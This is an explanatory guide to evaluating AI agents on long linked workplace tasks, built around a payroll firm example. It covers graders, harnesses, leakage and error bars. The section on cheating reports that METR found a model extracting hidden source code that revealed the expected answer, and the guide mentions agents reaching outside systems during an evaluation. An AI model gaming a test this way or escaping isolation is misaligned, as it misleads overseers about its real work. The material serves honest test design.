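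Across four models and four benchmarks, the models did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was GLM 4.7's on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. GPT-5 did about as well with either version on three of the benchmarks. In 454 cases, only one of the two attempts succeeded, and 64% of the time it was the one that started from human code. The split should have been close to even if authorship made no difference, so this is good evidence of a real gap for these models.

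The cause is less clear. Agent versions often handled bad input differently, for example by raising an error where the human version continued, or by silently filling in a default value. When they did, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. But an AI judge could trace the failure to such a difference in only 21% of the cases it examined.

Part of the gap may also come from the set-up. The people who wrote the tests for each issue had built their own solution on the human code, so the tests may suit solutions that start from that code. The human code may also have been in the models' training data. Patel and colleagues did not test human successors, which would have meant recruiting many developers. A person like the payroll firm's programmer would not necessarily have the same difficulty with agent code as an agent does.

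### Complexity, duplication and other static measures

A static measure is a number that a program calculates from the text of the code, without running it. Calculating one costs almost nothing, so it would be convenient if static measures could replace reviewers and successors.

The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. `evening_pay` has two `if` statements and therefore a complexity of 3, or 4 in tools that count the `and` separately. Both scores are low, but the programmer would reject the function because the clock correction is in the wrong place, which the measure can't detect.

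Orlanski and colleagues use complexity to measure what they call erosion, the tendency to keep adding logic to functions that are already complicated. They give each function a mass and calculate how much of the total sits in complicated functions:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. Some of these differences may arise because the agents were writing new programs from a specification, while many of the human projects were mature libraries.

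In the study's own data, erosion hardly predicted trouble at the next stage, as it should if it makes code hard to change. Its correlation was −0.018 with the next stage's pass rate and 0.167 with that stage's cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Similarly, Patel and colleagues found that none of the four static measures they applied to the first version of the code helped to predict which attempt would succeed.

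Different measures can also rank the same code in opposite ways. The SWE-CI study by Chen and colleagues compared successful AI solutions with human ones. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, a program that checks style rules such as naming and line length, but code from all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which takes complexity into account.

Once a measure counts towards a score, there are easy ways to improve it without improving the code:

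| Measure | How to improve the number and not the code |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Cut a long function in two at an arbitrary point |
| Duplication | Alter each copy slightly, or force unrelated rules into one shared function |
| Lines of code | Squeeze several steps into one line, or delete checks and comments |
| Style warnings | Run an automatic formatter, or add comments that switch the warnings off |
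| Test coverage (the share of lines that tests run) | Write tests that run the code and never check the result |

Suppose a program consists of one 100-line function with a complexity of 12, so its erosion is 100%. If the agent splits it into two 50-line functions with complexities of 7 and 6, neither exceeds 10 and the erosion falls to zero. But the code may be harder to follow, because the reader has to keep track of everything the first function passes to the second.

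Something similar can happen without any intent to cheat. Orlanski and colleagues gave agents a prompt that listed wasteful patterns to avoid. GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. However, the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models that got this prompt, that share fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The agents' code started cleaner, but in most cases it still got worse from stage to stage.

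The payroll firm should therefore keep static measures out of the agent's score and use them to direct the programmer's attention. If the complexity of one overtime function jumps from 8 to 40 during task 6, she should read that function first.

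## Rubrics, expert comparison and AI graders

A program can't check some of the work in the payroll test. In task 11, for example, the finance manager asks why sick pay rose by 18% last year and what the firm could do about it, and the candidate writes her a two-page memo. The firm can mark each memo against a rubric, have an expert compare it blind with a professional's memo, or ask the finance manager whether she would use it.

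| Method | What the grader decides | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Which of the listed criteria the work meets | Any merit or fault that nobody listed |
| Blind comparison | Which of two pieces of work is better | Whether either is good enough |
| Acceptability | Whether the user would accept the work | How far it is above or below the standard |

### A rubric as a tree of criteria

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, wrote rubrics for work that takes experts at least several days. An agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper, writing all the code from scratch. The benchmark uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper:

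1. They started with the overall outcome, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions.
2. They split it into smaller outcomes, and kept splitting until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes.
3. They weighted each item against the others in its branch by importance, which may differ from difficulty.

The 20 rubrics are trees with a total of 8,316 criteria at their lowest level, and a grader marks each criterion pass or fail. The score for a branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and this calculation repeats up the tree until the paper has a single score.

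The rubric, which the agent never sees, has three kinds of criteria: whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether its results match the paper's. Matching the results would by definition be enough to reproduce the paper, but agents find that especially hard, so Starace and colleagues used the other two kinds to give partial credit. An agent can therefore score well above zero without reproducing any results. The researchers also rerun the agent's code on a clean machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.

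The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, which is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. These models are long out of date, but the human result shows that even a skilled person may finish far below 100%.

The payroll firm can build a much smaller tree for the sick-pay memo. The weights are in brackets, and the last column shows the marks for one invented memo.

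| Branch | Criterion | Share of total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures (3) | The size of the rise matches the payroll records (1) | 16.7% | Pass |
| Figures (3) | The memo separates extra sick days from higher daily pay (2) | 33.3% | Pass |
| Explanation (2) | It identifies the two warehouse teams behind most of the rise (2) | 22.2% | Pass |
| Explanation (2) | It makes clear that the records don't give reasons for absence (1) | 11.1% | Fail |
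| Usefulness (1) | It sorts the figures by department (1) | 8.3% | Pass |
| Usefulness (1) | It offers at least two options and their costs (1) | 8.3% | Pass |

A criterion's share of the total is its branch's share multiplied by its own share within the branch. For the warehouse teams, that share is 2/6 × 2/3 = 22.2%. The firm should calculate these shares before using the rubric, because adding a criterion to a branch reduces the share of every other criterion in it.

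This memo scores 89%, but it names a warehouse worker whose long illness accounts for part of the rise, so the finance manager can't circulate it. The firm could add a veto, under which any memo that reveals an employee's health scores zero, but someone has to anticipate the problem first. The Continual Learning Exam in effect makes every criterion a veto. That would be too strict here, because the finance manager could easily sort the figures herself.

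### PaperBench's AI grader

Marking one PaperBench attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an AI grader. The grader marks one criterion at a time, using the paper, the full rubric and usually the ten files it ranks as most relevant. Starace and colleagues then compared the grader's decisions with human experts' decisions on a separate set of attempts.

The comparison uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's passes that people also passed with the share of people's passes that the grader also passed. Random guessing scored 0.49, GPT-4o 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84. A higher price did not always mean a better grader, since GPT-4o cost about $120 per attempt and o3-mini only $66.

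Starace and colleagues conclude that o3-mini is a reasonable stand-in for a human grader. This is fair for ranking agents that are far apart, but the percentages themselves may be off. With thousands of criteria, it is tempting to assume that the grader's errors cancel out. They don't, even if the grader is equally likely to make a mistake in either direction. Take a grader that gets 10% of real passes and 10% of real fails wrong, and criteria with equal weights. An agent that deserves 20% receives

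0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%

while one that deserves 80% receives 74%. The weak agent looks better than it is, the strong one looks worse, and marking more criteria doesn't help.

Saving money by checking less is also risky. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it, which cuts the cost of grading to about $10. For o1, scores on this version correlated at only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark.

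### Blind comparison with a professional

Patwardhan and colleagues wanted GDPval's method to work for legal documents, slide decks and videos. GDPval covers 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly at a computer, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average and, in a few cases, several weeks.

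The researchers compared models with people on 220 of these tasks. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and its files, ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explains the ranking. The grader doesn't need a list of criteria, so an unexpected merit or fault can still count. In these explanations, the most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost most often because of its formatting.

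The method takes about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. Each model attempted all 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons at more than an hour each. Ranking several models' work together would save some of that time.

Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. They may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Removing these habits would make the source harder to guess, but it would also change the work the experts are supposed to judge. An easier precaution is to ask graders afterwards who they think wrote each piece. If they guess correctly much more than half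 the time, the firm can check whether they rate the agent's work lower when they recognise it.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. The payroll agent's memo might beat newcomers' memos 60% of the time because the newcomers wrote poor ones, and the finance manager might reject both. A win rate also doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a disastrous one. An agent whose memos are always slightly worse than a professional's would have a win rate of zero, while one that wins nine times in ten and reveals somebody's illness in the tenth memo would score 90%.

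### Would the client accept it?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried writing a detailed rubric for each project but abandoned the approach because an agent's product could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design work. They switched to holistic review, in which an evaluator judges the work as a whole.

The index contains 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis, and freelancers had already completed nearly all of them. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. An evaluator looks at the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the agent's work. The evaluator passes the agent's work if they judge that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They also write down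 their reasons. The agent's score is the percentage of its projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% in the October 2025 results. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this score is a baseline for measuring progress rather than an estimate of what current agents can do.

Acceptability scores this low can hardly separate one agent from another, so Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of agents on the same project. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that an agent's work will be preferred. These ratings showed steady improvement among agents that almost never produced acceptable work.

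Acceptability has the opposite problem when most work passes, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish clever work from unoriginal work. The Decoder reports that the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun would have accepted most of the agents' ideas, but that he praised one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 as clever and found many of the others unoriginal.

The evaluators in the index were trained workers and subject experts who had to imagine a client. In METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR staff scored evaluations designed by AI models. These staff were much closer to real users because they build such evaluations for a living.

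Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, for example if a design passes when it is worth discussing. "Useful" may also be a journalist's loose paraphrase of a higher grade on METR's scale. Either way, the models improved over the year, but the best were still marginal. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

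The payroll firm can avoid this confusion by defining its standard before anyone reads a memo. "I would send this to the board after no more than ten minutes of editing" is much clearer than "useful". The firm should also publish the wording of each grade and how many memos received it.

### Checking an AI grader against people

The finance manager can't read hundreds of memos, so the firm would like an AI grader to predict her verdicts. PaperBench's results are encouraging, but its grading criteria are narrow and mostly factual. In METR's update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task closer to judging whether a memo is good.

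To find out how well the AI grader predicts her verdicts, the firm needs a double-marked sample:

1. It collects 100 memos from several agents and from people, including some bad ones.
2. The finance manager and her deputy each pass or fail every memo, without knowing who wrote it or what anyone else decided.
3. The AI grader marks the same memos. The firm must have written and adjusted its instructions using different memos, or the check will make it look better than it is.

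At 15 minutes per memo, this takes the two people 50 hours between them. Here are some invented results:

| | Manager passes | Manager fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| AI grader fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80% of the memos, but two graders who pass most of what they see will often agree by luck. If each passed 70% at random, both would pass a memo 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is

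κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the AI grader achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With 100 memos, the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.71. With 400 memos, it would narrow to 0.43 to 0.62.

Whether a kappa of 0.52 is good enough depends on how well people agree with each other. If the manager and her deputy reach only 0.55, the AI grader is almost as good a substitute for her as the deputy is, but if they reach 0.85, it is a poor one. The table also shows that the AI grader passed 10 of the 30 memos the manager rejected. At that rate, about a third of the bad memos would get through, which kappa alone doesn't show.

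#### What the published agreement figures mean

GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below people. If each comparison were a choice between two equally likely winners, chance agreement would be 50%, and the kappas, which correct for chance, would be about 0.32 for the grader and 0.42 for the experts. Ties complicate the real calculation, but the gap is probably larger than the 5% figure suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts over relying fully on the grader.

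An automated grader could agree with an expert more often than the 71% of the time that experts agree with each other. If each comparison has a right verdict and two experts each find it 82% of the time, with independent errors, they will agree about 0.82² + 0.18² = 71% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with either expert 82% of the time. On the same assumptions, a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time.

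On PaperBench, o1 as a grader matched the human verdict on 84% of criteria, compared with 48% for random guessing. Correcting for chance gives an agreement of roughly (0.84 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.69. This is much higher than GDPval's figures, as expected when each criterion is narrow enough for an expert to grade in 15 minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. But no agent completed more than 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree

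0.025² + 0.975² = 95%

of the time. If the 94% comes from work like this, it shows that evaluators agree most of the work is unacceptable, but gives almost no evidence that they would accept the same few pieces. A separate figure for the projects that at least one evaluator accepted would be more informative. The payroll firm should include plenty of borderline memos in its sample for the same reason.

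#### Length, style and model family

Even if an AI grader agrees well with people overall, its errors may all favour one candidate. The firm can check for three likely biases by changing one thing at a time.

To test for length, the firm takes 30 memos and makes each one 50% longer by repeating points already made. The finance manager would like these versions less, so the AI grader shouldn't pass more of them. To test for style, the firm writes up the same facts in two versions, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and bullet points. It can also add the sentence "I have checked every figure against the payroll records" to memos with wrong figures. If more of these memos pass with the sentence than without it, the grader is giving credit for the claim without checking it.

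A preference for work from the grader's own model family is harder to find, because that family may really write better memos. The firm therefore needs the human verdicts too. In this invented example, the AI grader belongs to family A:

| Author of the memos | AI grader passes | People pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 78% | 66% | 12 points |
| Family B | 64% | 62% | 2 points |

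The AI grader's pass rate is 12 percentage points higher than the human graders' for memos from its own model family and 2 points higher for memos from the other family, so its apparent favouritism is 10 points. Comparing only the AI grader's pass rates would have given 14 points, but 4 of those reflect better memos, since the human graders also passed more of them. If the difference holds up in a larger sample, the firm can switch to a grader from a third family or use several graders.

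PaperBench offers some indirect evidence on whether AI graders favor models from their own developer. Its grader was an OpenAI model, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the best score. That makes an overwhelming preference for OpenAI's models unlikely, though the grader could still have narrowed Claude's lead.

### Do rubrics turn open work back into a specification?

A detailed rubric specifies exactly what the grader should look for, and critics of AI benchmarks argue that this removes what makes real work hard. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with mechanical scoring favour clearly defined tasks over messy ones. Witkin has a similar objection to METR's automatically scored tasks.

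Hiding the rubric from the agent, as PaperBench does, answers part of the objection, because the agent still has to work out what matters. But it doesn't help a candidate whose good idea isn't in the rubric. If a memo shows that the rise in sick pay is mostly a bookkeeping error, it may be the most valuable memo and still fail the criterion about warehouse teams. PaperBench largely avoids this problem because a published paper already defines the right result, but most memos have no such target.

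The usual objection to judging work without a rubric is that the verdicts are too noisy to use. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may disagree about whether finished work was done well. GDPval's experts disagreed in 29% of cases, and when maintainers reviewed human-written code that their own projects had once merged, they rejected about a third of it. If verdicts vary this much between graders, an agent's score from a single grader will depend heavily on who that grader is.

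However, noise is easier to fix than an omission. If individual graders' marks correlate at r, the reliability of the average of n graders is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If two graders' scores correlate at r = 0.5, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of six has a reliability of 0.86. Extra graders don't remove errors they all share. For example, six graders using a rubric that omits privacy will all miss the employee named in the memo. Graders may also share a liking for polished formatting, but the firm can test for shared errors like these.

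Holistic review can also limit which tasks a test includes. Mazeika and colleagues rejected rubrics partly because rubrics failed to capture real work, but they also left out projects that evaluators couldn't easily judge on a web-based platform, such as back-end development. That would have excluded most of the payroll programmer's job.

The firm can find out how much its rubric misses by asking the finance manager for her verdict before she sees the rubric score. Suppose 40 memos score above 80% and she rejects 12 of them. If she rejects nine of the 12 because they name a sick employee, a rule that fails any memo doing so solves most of the problem. But if she has 12 different reasons, a longer rubric probably won't cover the next one. The firm should then use her verdict as the result and keep the rubric to identify which part of a rejected memo went wrong.

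## Running the test and computing the score

The payroll firm now has twelve tasks, records of how long people took on them and ways to grade the results, so it can start running agents. An agent's score also depends on settings that have little to do with payroll, such as how much it may spend. The firm should choose these settings before the first run, because afterwards it would be tempted to pick those that favour the agent it already prefers.

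### What to fix and report

The firm fixes seven settings and publishes them with the score. The limits here are invented.

| Setting | The firm's choice |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, with its reasoning effort set to high |
| Harness | The exact version the firm plans to deploy, with automatic updates switched off |
| Memory | Empty before task 1; notes carry over from task to task, but never from one run of the sequence to the next |
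| Spending limit | $15 for each hour the task takes an incumbent, or $900 for the sequence |
| Time limit | 24 hours per task |
| Network access | The model and the simulated workplace only |
| Permitted help | Messages to the simulated colleagues, and one revision after the programmer reviews the agent's code |

Exact versions matter because harnesses change often. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research showing that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. Over 35 consecutive releases, one harness nearly doubled its token use without significantly raising its score.

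The firm also needs some practice tasks for setting up the harness, since adjusting it on the test tasks would inflate the score. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR picks a harness and fixes technical problems on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The payroll firm can use old tickets from outside the weeks it chose for the test as practice tasks.

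### Why the score belongs to the model and harness together

A harness determines what stays in the model's context window, how errors are reported to the model, and when to retry or stop. These choices come up hundreds of times on a long job.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on SWE-bench Verified. With one model, Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on 445 tasks. The likely reason is that when a single response hit its length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. OpenCode lost 33 attempts as a result. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 45 harder tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so a tester who had tried only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode.

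Most changes of harness mattered less. When Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness, typically 13% of the outcomes on the hard tasks changed. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) similarly found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

Some published gaps are much larger. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Liu and Han object that most such comparisons run each combination only once, although ten reruns of one unchanged set-up have differed by up to 6 points. Luck may therefore explain part of the 9.5-point gap, but probably not all of it. Harnesses may also matter more in long linked work than in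 these studies, because they manage the agent's memory in such work. The large gap between Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw on the Continual Learning Exam is consistent with this.

A model does not always score highest in its developer's own harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations and found that Claude got its highest score in Claude Code on two benchmarks but not on a third, and that GPT never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither harness was consistently better.

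Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far a ranking can be trusted, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). On nine benchmarks, the reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding tasks cannot close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the highest possible reliability for ranking models is

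M / (M + H/n)

where M is the variance between models averaged over harnesses, H is the variance that comes from some models suiting some harnesses better, and n is the number of harnesses in the test. If M and H are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.80 with four. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability by at most 0.10.

The payroll firm is choosing a combination of model and harness, so it can test each model in the one harness it would use. A researcher who wants to make claims about the model itself needs to test it in several.

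### Spending and time limits

A low token limit makes an agent look worse, especially on long tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. It estimates that an hour-long task for a person takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week-long task takes billions. No model finished a simulated cyberattack that takes an expert about 20 hours until it could use at least 30 million tokens. For the best models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

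The payroll firm's spending limit for each task rises with the hours the incumbent takes to do it. If every task had the same limit, an agent might run out of money on a long pay run and have plenty left after a short query.

An agent may run out of money because it is stuck, not because the limit was too low. In a joint testing exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model often used up its tokens on a cyber benchmark, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate, probably because it was stuck. The firm can check whether its limit was too low by doubling it and rerunning the attempts that reached it. If the firm compares two agents, it should give them the same limits, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends.

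Time limits need the same check. In one of Liu and Han's runs, nine OpenCode attempts timed out at 96 minutes, while Claude Code had up to ten hours. When OpenCode got the longer limit, none of its attempts timed out, but the number of passes changed by only one.

### How answers leak

Many software benchmarks use bugs whose fixes are already public. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access.

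The payroll firm's own code has never been public, but the answer to task 8, the database update, may depend on a known database fault that other users have posted fixes for online. A real programmer would look it up, so blocking the web also removes legitimate help. The firm can instead supply copies of the database's manual and public help pages as they stood the day before the original ticket. AISI found that agents reached outside systems during one of its own evaluations in 2026, so a tester must check that the isolation works before relying on it.

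Reusing a sequence also leaks answers. An agent that keeps its notes from the first run begins the second knowing that the depot's clock is slow, so the firm empties the memory before task 1. The company that supplies the model may also store what the agent reads and train later models on it. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only suppliers that retain no data. Answers can also leak through the firm's staff, who may adjust the harness after each set of results until it suits these twelve tasks. An unused second sequence would show whether the improvement carries over.

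### Training on similar tasks

A developer can raise its models' scores by training them on the same kind of task, even without seeing any of the answers. *How to game the METR plot* applies this argument to METR's original suite. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range, so one or two more successes could raise a horizon considerably. Published descriptions also showed that many of these tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work.

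Developers have commercial reasons to train AI for machine-learning work, which would make METR's chart rise faster than AI's general ability. The author doesn't accuse them of aiming at the chart. The author also suspects that the chart understates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's general ability because of gaps in its training. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training for them on safety grounds.

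That explanation is a guess, and six tasks are too few to test it. In the comments, a METR employee rejected the post's separate claim that METR's choice of curve produces the exponential trend. The post's author eventually accepted this and called the overlap with developers' priorities the riskier problem. One of the original METR study's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons people misread time horizons.

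This kind of training matters less to the payroll firm. If a developer trains a model on thousands of payroll systems and its score goes up, the model has probably become better at the job the firm is filling. The score would be misleading only if someone used it to judge how well the model does other work.

### Private tasks and outside checks

Keeping the tasks private prevents developers from training on the exact answers, but outsiders then can't look for mistakes, which even careful testers make. When METR revised its suite for Time Horizon 1.1, it removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring programs had errors, or agents could easily pass without doing the work.

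METR publishes results for individual tasks, so ErnestScribbler could re-analyse them. Even this limited openness has a drawback, since the argument about training priorities relied on published task descriptions. Publishing is still worthwhile, because a list of topics helps a developer far less than the answers would, and outside analysts have found weaknesses in METR's estimates.

For each task, the payroll firm can publish the job duty it covers, the time people took and the results, along with one complete example task that the firm doesn't score. A programmer from another firm can read the remaining tasks under a confidentiality agreement and write a signed report on any faults. When the payroll firm replaces the task sequence, it can publish the old one with personal data removed.

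### Cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy to score better without solving the task as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

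| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but it also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

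Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model did properly, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the scoring program. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

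An employer has good reason to count cheating as failure, because an agent that cheats hasn't done the work. Before the first run, the payroll firm writes down this rule and a list of what it forbids, such as opening the grader's files or changing another user's name. Agents and newcomers get the same list. The wording of METR's tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the list is also part of the run conditions. Software flags suspicious attempts for review by two people who don't know how their decision will affect the score.

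Suppose an agent makes 240 attempts, passes 120 honestly and cheats on 12. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if the firm leaves those attempts out and 55% if cheating counts as success. The firm should publish all three scores, with the first as the main result. If later tasks depend on one the agent cheated on, the firm should replace the agent's result with a correct one before the test continues. It should also close the loophole and rerun the tasks the agent cheated on, which shows directly whether the agent can do them.

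### Why 240 results can be worth 56

The firm has only one sequence, so its results describe one stretch of one firm's work. Suppose 20 firms with similar payroll systems each build a sequence of 12 tasks. An agent attempts each sequence once and passes half of the 240 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the score, would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 240) = 3.2 percentage points

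Linked tasks tend to succeed or fail together. An agent that gets the overtime code wrong in task 6 may fail three later tasks for the same reason, and a firm with chaotic records makes all twelve tasks harder.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for this with clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. When all groups are the same size and every pair of tasks within a group has the same correlation, Miller's formula multiplies the variance by the design effect:

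design effect = 1 + (tasks per sequence − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so the 240 results carry as much information as 240 / 4.3, or about 56, independent tasks. The standard error is √(0.25 / 56) = 6.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 36% to 64% instead of 44% to 56%.

The tester can calculate the standard error without knowing the correlation by averaging the scores in each sequence and treating the 20 averages as the data. In this example the averages have a standard deviation of 30 points, so the standard error is 30 / √20 = 6.7 points. If the tasks were independent, the averages would have a standard deviation of only about 14 points. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates clustered standard errors automatically.

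Estimating the uncertainty of a time horizon takes a different method, because the horizon comes from a fitted curve. METR randomly samples groups of related tasks from its data, then tasks within those groups, then runs of those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times to see how much the horizon varies.

### More sequences, more tasks or more runs

If the 20 firms could afford another 240 attempts, they could spend them in three ways:

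| Use of 240 more attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 points |
| 20 new sequences | 4.7 points |
| 12 more tasks in each sequence | 6.4 points |
| A second run of each sequence | 4.9 to 6.4 points |

Adding new sequences reduces the standard error most because they bring in new firms. Lengthening sequences hardly reduces it, since the extra tasks share the same records and early mistakes. Even infinitely long sequences would leave a standard error of 6.1 points, assuming that tasks far apart correlate as strongly as neighbouring ones. If they correlate less, longer sequences help somewhat more.

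The value of a second run depends on where the correlation comes from. It is close to 4.9 points if most of the correlation comes from mistakes the agent makes in one run and not the next, and close to 6.4 if some firms' sequences are harder for the agent. These figures assume, as in an example from Miller, that the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks.

Repeating a task adds no information if the agent always gets the same result. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. AISI has released a tool, optstop, which it says keeps running where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. A tester who uses such a tool should fix the stopping rule in advance, to avoid stopping whenever the score looks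 good.

Some testers lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, to make the results of repeated runs more consistent. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks. Repeating each task averages out only the first kind of variation.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar advantage for variety when they ranked models. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. But a new sequence needs new tasks and another round of timing people, which cost the firm $54,000, while a second run of the payroll sequence costs at most $900 plus grading.

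Comparing two agents on the same sequences reduces the noise in the comparison, because the same firms are hard for both. If each agent's score has a standard error of 6.7 points and their sequence averages correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points. It would be 9.5 points if the agents had faced different sequences. Even with the same sequences, a test with 20 of them would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 19 points or more. Having the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference would take about 70 sequences.

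The payroll firm can't build 70 sequences, but it can run its own sequence 20 times for at most $18,000. Those runs give a fair estimate of how an agent does on these twelve tasks and can show a clear difference between two agents on them. They don't show how well either agent would handle twelve different tasks next year, and the firm should say so when it reports its interval.

### What to publish besides the average

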